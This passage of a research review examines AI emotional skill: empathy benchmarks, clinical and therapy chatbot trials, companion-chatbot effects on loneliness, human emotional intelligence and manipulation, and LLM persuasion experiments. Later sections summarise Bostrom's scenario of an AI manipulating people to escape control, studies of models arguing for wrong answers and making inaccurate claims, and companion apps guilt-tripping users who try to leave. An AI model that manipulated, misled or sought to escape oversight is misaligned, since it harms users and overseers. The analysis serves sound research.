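| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +39 | +19 | +31 | −3 | +20 |
| Grok 4.20 | +38 | +5 | +31 | −14 | +13 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4 | +7 | +24 | −14 | +3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −43 | −36 | +15 | −21 | −22 |

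All 15 models scored below zero at holding a boundary, so on average the simulated user ended up worse off than at the start. The models only had to leave the user less frustrated and still willing to talk, not happy with the refusal. Some refused rigidly, with little comfort or explanation. Others wrote long, polite messages that avoided the user's concern. Zhu and colleagues suggest that ordinary training rewards warmth and encouragement, which is enough for comforting people but not for refusing them well.

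An AI playing an upset customer may not react like a real one, and each of the two AIs used as simulators scored its own model family's entry higher than the other simulator did. To check the rankings, Zhu and colleagues collected more than 4,000 judgments from people who talked to pairs of models and chose the better one. The human ranking correlated at 0.82 with one simulator's ranking and 0.70 with the other's, so the simulators get the order broadly right. But people put Gemini 3.1 Pro first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fourth. Gemini often used phrases such as "let's figure this out together", while Claude tended to speak as a helper from outside.

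These checks are better evidence for the ranking of the models than for where zero falls on the scale. A score of −3 or −10 depends on how easily the simulated user gets annoyed. No human customer service agents attempted the same scenarios, and they might score below zero too.

*EmoHarbor* (2026), which also uses simulated users, similarly found that almost all models did better on empathy and sounding human than on solving the user's problem, improving their mood or adapting to them as an individual.

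### Does emotional skill rise with general capability?

If emotional skill came with general intelligence, each new generation of models would be better at supporting people and influencing their feelings, even without training for it. Results from EQ-Bench, a 2023 test in which models judge how strongly characters in a short dialogue feel various emotions, seem to support this idea. Lubrano and colleagues note that EQ-Bench scores correlate strongly with scores on general reasoning benchmarks, and take this as a reason to doubt that the test measures emotional intelligence separately from general reasoning.

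FACET seems to show the opposite. To see how strong the evidence is, we can calculate the rank correlation between the two kinds of score in its table, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Ranking the nine models in FACET by recognition and by reply quality gives a Spearman correlation of about −0.32 in English and −0.30 in Chinese. Better recognition went with slightly worse replies, but with only nine models, a correlation has to be near 0.7 in either direction to rule out chance. FACET gives no sign that the two skills rise together among leading models, but it also doesn't show that one gets worse as the other improves.

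The results are easier to reconcile if we separate weak models from strong ones. When models differ greatly in ability, the more capable ones usually give better support, since a model has to keep track of what the user said to comfort them well. Qwen3-32B scored 26 points higher than the much smaller Qwen3-8B on EIBench. In *HEART*, the largest version of Llama 3.1 won 24% of its comparisons and the next largest won 14%. *EmoHarbor* found that models trained to reason before answering consistently did better than others.

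Among the leading models, general capability no longer predicts rank well. *HEART* ranks Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the later Claude 4 Opus, and the small GPT-4.1 Mini above Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These differences probably come from how each company trained its model to talk.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of training directly. They had Qwen3-8B practice on about 2,000 scenarios with a simulated user, rewarding it for the outcome of the conversation and for each message that left the user calmer or more trusting. Its average rose from −22 to +22, level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Meanwhile, its scores on general tests hardly moved:

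| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 70.0 | 67.9 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 58.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 90.4 | 90.1 |

The model scored lower with the other simulator, at +17, so it had learned partly to please the AI it practiced with. But that score was still 40 points above where it started, and the model also improved on two outside benchmarks. AI systems scored all the gains, so we don't know how much of the improvement people would notice. Even so, this is the best evidence that developers can greatly improve a small model's emotional skills without making it generally more intelligent. Holding a boundary remained the hardest part, and the trained model's score there only reached zero.

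None of these benchmarks includes a model released since mid-2026. The newest models they cover are from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If the pattern holds, newer models will be better at following complicated conversations, but they will be better at refusing kindly only if their developers trained them to.

### Live consultations with doctors and patients

Google's medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has had some of the most realistic tests. In earlier studies, actors played patients in text chats, and AMIE did as well as primary care doctors or better. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. Before an urgent care appointment, each patient described their problem to AMIE in a text chat, and AMIE asked questions and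 suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

The patients reported high satisfaction, and their attitudes toward AI improved. The supervising doctors, who watched every chat, never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. But no patients had the same chat with a human instead, so the study can't show whether AMIE was better or worse than a human at making them feel heard. The patients rated AMIE only after the supervising doctor had talked to them, answered their concerns and corrected any errors, so some of their satisfaction may have been with the doctor. The researchers also excluded patients with mental health complaints, for whom emotional skill matters most.

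Another study compared AMIE with doctors by text, by voice and by video. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) gives pilot results with actors as patients, scored automatically. These scores measure clinical work, not empathy, but they suggest that text-only comparisons put doctors at a disadvantage:

| Score for questioning the patient (%) | Text | Voice | Video |
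|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 78 | 78 | 82 |
| Primary care doctors | 58 | 78 | 73 |

AMIE led by 21 points in text, about 1 in voice and 9 on video. The pilot was small, so these figures are rough. But the doctors gained 20 points when they talked instead of typing, while AMIE's score didn't improve. If doctors express warmth through their voices and faces as well as they ask questions aloud, empathy ratings based on written replies are too low for them. But an AI that can talk and see isn't limited to text either.

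### Therapy sessions on a human scale

Therapists spend whole sessions responding to someone's feelings, and they have standard scales for judging how well they do it. In one early comparison, a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each held 45-minute text sessions with someone playing a patient. Both used cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people identify and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Psychiatric News (2025) reports that 43% of the 75 mental health professionals who read the transcripts found the psychiatrist very skillful, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. The comparison included only one psychiatrist and a model that was already old, so we can learn little from it about therapists in general or current chatbots.

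In a larger 2026 study, *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, the Danish psychologist Arthur Herbener and colleagues gave 65 students with mild or moderate distress, such as anxiety about presentations, a 30-minute session with a chatbot. A second model tracked the time and prompted the chatbot to move from building rapport to discussing the problem and trying a technique. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, where 40 out of 66 points counts as competent.

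Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that the chatbot averaged 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies. It reached 40 in only 30 of the 65 sessions. It did better than the therapists at showing empathy, validating feelings and working together with the client, but worse at identifying the beliefs behind a problem, guiding people to discover things for themselves and fitting the treatment to the person. The benchmarks showed the same split between a warm tone and adapting to an individual.

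How the chatbot compares depends on which human studies we use. It was 0.30 standard deviations behind against all of them, but only 0.08 behind against the six with the best methods, a gap that could easily be chance. It was 0.52 ahead against five studies of medium quality. The overall deficit must therefore come mostly from the remaining studies, which were presumably the weakest.

The comparison is indirect in other ways too. The human therapists had different clients, probably often with more serious problems, and the raters knew they were scoring an AI. The scale was designed for recordings, where raters can hear a therapist's tone of voice. None of this suggests a large error in one particular direction, but we can learn little from a two-point difference. The variation between sessions is more informative, because the same chatbot was competent with some students and not with others.

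Herbener told Dolan that future assessments should also cover sycophancy, since therapists often need to challenge what a client believes.

### What happens over weeks and months?

In 2025, Heinz and colleagues published a trial testing whether Therabot, a chatbot that provides therapy, helps people get better. Herbener and colleagues describe its effects on depression and anxiety as clinically relevant and about as large as those usually found for face-to-face therapy, but add that the result could prove to be "a fortunate anomaly". Similar effects in separate trials don't mean that a chatbot would match a therapist in a direct comparison, because the size of an effect depends on who took part and what the comparison group received. Still, the trial is evidence that conversations with a chatbot built for treatment can help people for longer than the few minutes that most empathy studies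 cover.

Ordinary chatbots are not designed around a treatment plan with an end. OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial of daily chatbot use in 2025. According to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), the people who used the chatbot most were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and depended on it more emotionally. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use could be a result of loneliness as well as a cause. The worst patterns appeared among people who had already used a companion chatbot in a problematic way, or who became attached easily and socialized little.

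*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports no such harm in an experiment that assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, but with about 90 people per group, the trial could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

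Three weeks may be too short for either benefits or harms to build up. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, especially when people felt heard, but continued use could deepen their disconnection from others. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, for about a year. Those who kept using it for companionship had lower well-being later, apparently because they had less contact with people. But only 439 of the 1,182 users who took the first survey took the second, and the researchers' statistical correction can't fully make up for that loss. The study also couldn't rule out that something else, such as a breakup or depression, had led people both to withdraw from others and to keep chatting.

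In a much-publicized study, students expected this kind of harm from emotionally intelligent chatbots. Across two experiments, with 167 and 350 students, participants read about a chatbot, imagined being lonely and talking to it, and predicted how they would feel. Those who read about an emotionally intelligent chatbot expected to feel better in themselves but less connected to other people than those who read about a more robotic one. PsyPost reported the results under the headline *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*, although the experiments didn't measure anyone's social ties. The students' predictions may be right, but they aren't evidence of what happens to people who use such chatbots.

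The most direct test is to have people stop using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who did so became less lonely than a comparison group. The effect was larger for people whose ChatGPT accounts were older. It didn't depend on how many hours a day they had spent with AI, though it probably would have if the time itself had been making them lonely. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of long-term users' routines, so giving it up changes more of their day. Giving it up also meant losing help with everyday tasks, so some people may have become less lonely because they had to ask a colleague or a friend instead.

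## Are emotionally intelligent people better at manipulating others?

The fear that emotionally skilled AI could manipulate people draws on an older, popular idea that anyone who understands feelings can also exploit them. The evidence for this idea is limited. Manipulative people score slightly lower than others on emotional intelligence tests, and researchers have rarely checked whether high scorers succeed more often when they try to manipulate someone.

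### A skill that can serve any goal

Popular writing in the 1990s treated emotional intelligence almost as a form of good character. Kilduff, Chiaburu and Menges objected in *Strategic use of emotional intelligence in organizational settings* (2010) that researchers had focused on its helpful effects and neglected its selfish uses. They proposed that emotionally intelligent employees might target the people who matter most to their careers, show or hide feelings for gain, lead colleagues to mistake the cause of their own emotions, and control who hears emotionally charged information.

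Government Executive's *The Dark Side of Emotional Intelligence* (2014) gives an example from a computer company. A manager told a colleague how excited everyone was about his project, while quietly distancing the manager's own organization from it so that the colleague would take the blame when it failed. People clearly do such things, but the example doesn't show whether this manager understood emotions any better than managers who behave decently. Kilduff and his co-authors proposed a theory but did not test it.

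### Jekyll and Hyde

In the best-known test, *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*, Côté, DeCelles and colleagues (2011) studied emotion-regulation knowledge, or knowing how best to change one's emotions so that a situation turns out well. They predicted that this knowledge would help people pursue the goals they already had, good or bad.

In the first of the two studies described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, participants reported how central kindness and compassion were to their sense of self, which psychologists call moral identity. They then played a game in which each person took points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a player's chance of winning a lottery, but if everyone took the maximum, there would be no lottery. People with a strong moral identity treated the group better, and this link was stronger among those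 who knew more about regulating emotions.

The second study looked at Machiavellianism, a cynical and calculating readiness to use other people. The 252 participants (average age 39) rated their agreement with statements such as "anyone who completely trusts anyone else is asking for trouble". They also reported whether they had done things like publicly embarrassing someone at work. More Machiavellian people reported treating coworkers worse, and again the link was stronger among those who knew more about regulating emotions.

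Statisticians call this an interaction, and it is easy to read too much into one. The usual model looks like this:

harm = a + b × Machiavellianism + c × knowledge + d × (Machiavellianism × knowledge)

A positive *d* means that Machiavellianism has a larger effect on harm in more knowledgeable people, but knowledge can still reduce harm for most people. In an invented example where *c* is −0.1, *d* is 0.1 and everything is measured in standard deviations from the average, the effect of extra knowledge on harm is −0.1 + 0.1 × Machiavellianism. This effect is negative for someone of average Machiavellianism, zero for someone one standard deviation above average, and positive only for the most Machiavellian 16% or so.

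So the value of *c* matters a lot, and accounts of it differ. A review of this literature, *Does Emotional Intelligence have a “Dark” Side* (Davis and Nichols, 2016), reports in a table that emotion-regulation knowledge was associated with less mistreatment of coworkers overall, but in the text it reports no direct relation between the two.

The two studies also differ in that the first recorded what people did in a game, while the second relied on what they admitted to. Humiliating a coworker in public is unkind, but it requires no social skill and isn't manipulation in the sense of deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses.

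Côté's summary, that emotional intelligence "is not character", fits the results well. It may also explain why ability tests had almost no correlation (0.01) with harmful behavior at work in the meta-analysis Michael Robinson cites. If knowledge helps some people behave well and others behave badly, the two effects could cancel out. But we would also see a correlation of zero if such knowledge had no effect on harmful behavior.

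### Asking people whether they manipulate

Austin, Farrelly and colleagues (2007), in *Emotional intelligence, Machiavellianism and emotional manipulation*, wrote a questionnaire on emotional manipulation because existing emotional intelligence measures didn't cover it. They gave it to two samples, of 199 and 341 people. Those who reported more emotional manipulation were more Machiavellian, but they weren't significantly more or less emotionally intelligent. The more Machiavellian participants did worse on both self-report and ability measures of emotional intelligence.

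Later results are mixed. Davis and Nichols describe a study by Grieve and Mahar in which self-reported emotional intelligence had a correlation of 0.29 with emotional manipulation. That accounts for about 8% of the variation in manipulation between people, and among women the correlation was only 0.07. In the same review, a study by Bacon and Regan found roughly the reverse, with emotional intelligence linked to more use of Machiavellian tactics in women and less in men. Because the pattern reversed between studies, chance or differences in the questionnaires are more likely explanations than a real difference between men and women.

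Nagler and colleagues (2014) looked for interactions like the one Côté and colleagues had found, but with emotional manipulation as the outcome. Among 594 participants, the link between manipulation and social and emotional skills depended on how narcissistic or psychopathic people were. They report no such effect in their abstract for Machiavellianism, the trait that had mattered in the earlier study. These results are consistent with the general idea that personality affects how people use their skills, but they don't clearly replicate the earlier finding on Machiavellianism.

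A newer questionnaire separates tactics that the first one combined. *Associations of the managing the emotions of others MEOS scale with personality* (Austin, Saklofske and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes making someone feel worse, through criticism or undermining, from inauthentic tactics such as flattery, sulking and inducing guilt. The second group is closer to what most people mean by manipulation. Davis and Nichols report that among 369 participants, those with higher self-reported emotional intelligence were less likely to worsen other people's moods. This link was much weaker among disagreeable people, which suggests that emotional intelligence restrained them less, not that it made them nastier.

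Davis and Nichols reviewed only studies that had found a statistically significant dark effect, and they excluded 14 that raised the possibility but found no significant effect. Their review is a useful catalogue of ways emotional intelligence might go wrong, but it can't show how common these effects are, because it would look much the same if most studies had found nothing.

### Do manipulative people have more emotional skill?

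Psychologists often group Machiavellianism with psychopathy and narcissism as the "dark triad". Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of remorse with impulsive, antisocial behavior. Narcissism involves feeling superior, wanting admiration and exploiting others to get it. If emotional intelligence were useful for manipulating others, we might expect people with these traits to have a lot of it.

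They don't. Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*, pooled 38 studies. After correcting for measurement error, they found correlations with emotional intelligence of −0.29 for Machiavellianism, −0.17 for psychopathy and 0.02 for narcissism. A larger meta-analysis of 71 studies, which forms part of a dissertation by Michels (2021), *Die dunkle Triade der Persönlichkeit*, gives these average correlations before any correction:

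| Trait | Ability tests | Self-reports | Managing emotions (ability tests only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| Psychopathy | −0.18 | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| Narcissism | −0.13 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

With the correction, the correlation between Machiavellianism and scores on ability tests becomes −0.31, the same as Miao and colleagues found. The two teams drew on much of the same literature, so the match is not independent confirmation.

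The last column is the most surprising, since managing emotions is the branch that should be most useful to a manipulator. It is also the least certain, with only seven studies for psychopathy, five for Machiavellianism and two for narcissism. Nearly all the ability results come from a single test, the MSCEIT. A manipulative person who knows which answer is scored as correct but gives another because they prefer it would lose points. Michels suggests instead that people with these traits spend less time being kind and so learn less about how to do it. Under both explanations, a low score might partly reflect little interest in helping people rather than an inability to influence them.

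The link between narcissism and emotional intelligence depends on how researchers measure emotional intelligence. In *Comparative analysis of Dark Triad traits*, Denogent, Megías-Robles and colleagues (2025) gave 222 Spanish students a self-report questionnaire and an ability test, the MSCEIT. The more narcissistic students rated their own emotional skills higher but scored lower on the test. Studies that rely on self-reports could therefore overestimate narcissists' emotional intelligence.

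Miao and colleagues conclude that their results don't support a dark side of emotional intelligence, and even suggest using emotional intelligence scales to screen out Machiavellian and psychopathic job applicants. Both conclusions go too far. The negative average correlation shows that manipulative people tend to have slightly less emotional skill, but not how the skilled ones among them use it, which is what Côté and colleagues asked.

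The correlations are also far too small for screening. If both qualities follow a bell curve, we can calculate how many people with above-average emotional intelligence are also above average in Machiavellianism. For the uncorrected correlation of −0.23, with the angle in radians:

share = 1/2 + arcsin(−0.23) / π ≈ 0.43

If an employer hired only from people with above-average emotional intelligence scores, 43% of that group would still be more Machiavellian than average. The share would be 50% if there were no correlation between the two traits.

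### Fooling people in practice

Most of these studies asked people about themselves, and people who manipulate others may overrate their skill at it. Michels cites several studies in which people with dark traits described themselves as successful deceivers. Researchers have to observe these people trying to deceive others to find out whether they are right.

Michels and two co-authors had 50 participants, most of them students, each tell three short stories on video, two true and one invented. Thirteen raters then tried to pick out the invented one. On average, 61% of the raters picked the wrong story, compared with the 67% expected from random guessing, so they did only slightly better than chance.

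Neither the dark traits nor general intelligence clearly helped participants lie. Success at lying had correlations of 0.14 with psychopathy, −0.02 with Machiavellianism and −0.09 with narcissism, none of them significant. One component of psychopathy, antisocial behavior, had a significant correlation of 0.30, but the researchers hadn't predicted it and couldn't explain it. With so few participants, the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a link as weak as the one it found for psychopathy. It can rule out that people with dark traits have a large advantage at lying, but not a small one. The participants also had an hour to prepare and nothing to gain by succeeding, unlike most people who lie outside a study.

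This experiment didn't measure emotional intelligence, but an earlier one by Wright, Berry and Bird did. They had people lie during a group discussion and, according to Michels, found no significant relationship between emotional intelligence and success at lying.

The best evidence that emotional intelligence helps people manipulate others comes from an experiment on faking emotions. Davis and Nichols report that Porter and colleagues asked 100 people, three quarters of them women, to display emotions they didn't feel. Those who rated themselves higher on emotional intelligence, especially on perceiving and expressing emotions, faked more convincingly and for longer, but they were no better at hiding emotions they did feel. Faking emotions convincingly is useful to manipulators, as it is to nurses and waiters, but it doesn't show that someone can get others to act against their own interests.

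Emotional intelligence may not protect people from deception either. In a study of 116 people that Davis and Nichols also describe, those who rated themselves higher in emotional intelligence were overconfident about spotting lies and responded more emotionally to the people deceiving them.

### Understanding a feeling without sharing it

A more specific worry is about people who have cognitive empathy without affective empathy, who could work out what frightens you without being troubled by your fear. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* describes this as a common theory of how psychopathic people charm and manipulate others. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* uses the term "emotion paradox" for a similar pattern, in which psychopathic people understand emotional information but don't let it guide what they do.

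The first half of the theory, the missing affective empathy, has fairly good support. The meta-analysis *Cold hearts and dark minds* found that affective empathy had an average correlation of −0.35 with psychopathy, −0.29 with Machiavellianism and −0.13 with narcissism. These correlations are moderate at most, so many people with high psychopathy scores share other people's feelings to some degree.

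It is more doubtful that people high in psychopathy have intact cognitive empathy. In *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, Campos, Pasion and colleagues combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Groups with higher psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower in affective empathy and 0.22 lower in cognitive empathy. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average member of the higher-psychopathy group has more cognitive empathy than about 41% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

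Other research finds no deficit. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* reports a nonsignificant correlation of only 0.09 between prisoners' psychopathy scores and their scores on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. A review by Larsen and colleagues, cited in *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, found no consistent evidence of any kind of empathy deficit in psychopathy. The studies disagree about whether psychopathic people read others slightly worse than average or about as well, but none suggests that they read others better. Prison samples might miss the most skillful manipulators, who may never get caught, but this guess would be hard to test.

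People with dark triad traits seem to manipulate others more often. Michels cites experiments in which scores on dark triad questionnaires predicted deceptive behavior. But part of the link between psychopathy and self-reported manipulation is circular, because psychopathy questionnaires include questions about manipulating people.

People with dark traits might also be better at manipulating others. Guilt and fear of being caught can make a lie less convincing, so people who feel little of either might lie better, and frequent liars get more practice. But Michels's experiment gave little support for this, and the dissertation cites other studies in which dark traits didn't predict success. A lack of affective empathy seems to remove a reason not to exploit people, without making anyone much better at it.

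### Capacity and inclination

Research on humans has mostly addressed whether people want to manipulate others, which is a separate question from whether they can. Dark traits, low agreeableness and weak moral identity are related to how people choose to treat others. Scores on emotional intelligence tests are only weakly correlated with that choice, mostly in the direction of slightly better behavior.

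One modest result, from people faking emotions, suggests that emotionally intelligent people are more capable of manipulating others, but a result from people lying in a group showed no effect. Research on careers offers some indirect support. *Political Skill Camouflages Machiavellianism* treats social skill as separate from dark traits and cites studies in which such skill helped narcissistic and psychopathic people at work. But career success doesn't prove manipulation, and emotional intelligence tests don't measure political skill.

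A better test would separate the ability to manipulate from the inclination to do it. Researchers could measure people's emotional intelligence with an ability test, pay all of them to talk a stranger into a bad choice in a harmless game, and count how often they succeed. If high scorers succeeded more often, emotional intelligence would help people manipulate others, even though most people who have it never use it that way.

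## Do warmth and emotional skill make language models better manipulators?

With language models, researchers have run part of the experiment that is missing for people. They paid participants to answer quiz questions correctly while a chatbot tried to talk them into wrong answers, and the chatbot often succeeded. In experiments so far, models seem to have persuaded people mostly with facts, confident wording and a lot of text. There is little sign that warmth or emotional skill helped, but the experiments were short, and warmth might matter most in relationships that last for months.

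### The argument in steps

The best-known version of this worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which lists six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world, including hacking, strategizing and social manipulation. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to that chapter, explains that an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, gain support and get people to do what it wants. An AI that started without social skills might still build them if it were very good at AI research.

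Bostrom wrote this almost a decade before ChatGPT took its first emotional intelligence test. To use the test scores and empathy ratings as evidence for Bostrom's scenario, we would need an argument like this:

1. Models know a lot about emotions in general.
2. So they can work out what a particular person feels and why.
3. So they can change how that person feels.
4. So they can change what the person believes or does, even against the person's interests.
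5. More capable models will do all this better than any human.

The emotional intelligence tests support only the claim that models have general knowledge about emotions, because the people in the tests are fictional. The evidence that models can read a particular person is mixed, since they tend to do better when people state their feelings than when they hide them. Models can also change people's feelings, at least when those people want to feel better, as the angry workers did.

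Nobody in the empathy studies tried to get a recipient to do something harmful or unwelcome, so the claims about beliefs, actions and superhuman skill need separate evidence. Most of that evidence comes from research on persuasion, which includes changing people's minds by fair means as well as by manipulation.

### Debating an opponent who knows your background

If reading people makes a model more persuasive, it should argue better when it knows something about its listener. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people each debate either GPT-4 or another participant online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition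 on a 5-point scale before and after the debate.

The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher against GPT-4 with personal data than against a human without it, which is an odds ratio of 1.81. We can convert this into how often GPT-4 would be the more persuasive of the two, leaving out ties:

share = odds ratio / (1 + odds ratio) = 1.81 / 2.81 ≈ 0.64

The table applies the same formula to the other comparisons:

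| Comparison | First opponent more persuasive, % | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data, human without | 64 | 56 to 72 |
| GPT-4 without personal data, human without | 55 | 46 to 64 |
| Human with personal data, human without | 46 | 37 to 55 |
| GPT-4 with personal data, GPT-4 without | 60 | 49 to 69 |

The last row matters most because it isolates what GPT-4 gained from the data. The original article reported a significant gain (P = 0.04), and much of the concern about the study focused on this result. But *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the gain is no longer significant (P = 0.07). GPT-4 may well have benefited from the data, but the study is too small to establish that.

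GPT-4 also won without much warmth. It relied heavily on logic and facts, while the human debaters expressed more support and trust, told more stories and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponents. But the researchers had restricted GPT-4's style by telling it to write only one or two sentences at a time and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. That left it little room to build rapport, so the study doesn't show how well a warmer GPT-4 would have done.

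Age and political affiliation are also poor guides to what someone is feeling. In an earlier study, tailoring political messages to people's demographics didn't make them more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stress in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that they tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and that they expect other studies to find an advantage for tailoring.

### Claude against paid persuaders

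In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two choices per question. During the quiz, a persuader argued in a live chat for an assigned answer, which was wrong for about half of the questions. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

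When Claude argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 89% of the time, compared with 85% when a human did. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, they chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% when a human did. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, while those given arguments for wrong answers got 62% right when a human made them and 55% when Claude did.

Claude therefore deceived people in a way that cost them money, which fits the definition of manipulation, and it did so better than humans who were paid to succeed. A second model, DeepSeek V3, was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall, but it also did better at arguing for wrong answers (35% compared with 28%).

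Neither model needed much emotional skill for this. A quiz taker who is unsure about a trivia question wants information, and Claude supplied a lot of it, averaging 70 words per question compared with 14 for the human persuaders. It also used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and this confident wording statistically accounted for part of its lead. Compliance was higher when messages were more positive, but Claude's messages were no more positive than the human ones, so tone can't explain its lead. The researchers measured tone with software that scores wording as positive or negative, a crude measure that would miss whether a message responded well to someone's doubts.

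Claude's lead also shrank by about one point per question during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. Quiz takers seem to have become suspicious. They went along with Claude 60% of the time after a question on which it had argued for the wrong answer and they had stayed confident in the right one, compared with 73% otherwise. They did not lose trust in human persuaders in this way. This weakens the idea that a model could manipulate the same person repeatedly, although lies are unusually easy to notice in a trivia quiz.

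Claude's win also doesn't mean that models generally persuade better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes studies in which models did as well as people or better, and others in which they did worse. Differences in context explained much of the variation in results.

### Facts worked better than listening

The largest study of what makes a model persuasive compared an approach based on facts with one based on listening. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

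The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. Models moved opinions by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to provide facts and evidence. Another instruction was to use deep canvassing, a door-to-door campaigning technique in which the canvasser draws out people's views and listens to them before arguing. Of the eight instructions, this one comes closest to the skills that are rated highly in empathy studies, but it worked significantly less well than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values also worked less well.

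This is the best evidence against the idea that warmth makes a model more persuasive, but it has limits. Conversations were capped at ten turns, so turns spent asking and listening left fewer for presenting evidence. Part of the effect of doorstep conversations may come from a stranger giving up an evening to listen, which a chatbot can't imitate. The result also concerns political opinions, and people may respond differently when deciding whether to leave a partner or lend someone money.

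The table shows how much various changes added to a model's persuasive effect:

| Change | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o version of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Selecting the Llama models' most persuasive replies with a reward model | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

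The reward model worked much like those developers use to make chatbots likeable, but it predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind. The replies it selected contained more factual claims, and across all the conditions in the study, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The model could also have selected for warmth if the most persuasive replies were the warmest, but we don't know whether it did.

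When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Inaccuracy doesn't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive. But someone who changes their mind because of many confident claims, some of them false, has still been misled. A model can mislead people this way without emotional skill, so a low score on an emotional intelligence test wouldn't make it safe.

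### Will smarter models persuade better?

Hackenburg and colleagues' results also bear on the claim that more capable models will surpass any human. Larger models were more persuasive, by 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. At that rate, doubling the average effect of 9.4 points would take about a million times as much computing power.

Training methods affected persuasiveness more than size did. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be equally large, but the newer one was much more persuasive. It also beat GPT-4.5, which is thought to be several times larger. Among models that companies had trained with their own methods, size had no reliable effect. The same seemed to be true of emotional skill among the leading models.

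The finding that persuasiveness grows slowly with model size is not very reassuring. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and developers have since improved their models a great deal through training. A developer who trained a model to persuade could probably make faster progress than the trend suggests. Even in this study, the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

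### Appealing to feelings at the moment of goodbye

The persuasion studies mostly tested arguments. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied appeals to emotion in apps that offer AI friends and partners. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, and they collected 200 replies to the goodbyes from each of six apps.

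In five of the apps, 37% of the replies to a user's goodbye tried to keep the user from leaving. Some expressed hurt at being abandoned, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some ignored the goodbye. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, never did this.

To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six fixed replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same kinds of reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, on a scale from 0 to 100:

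| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
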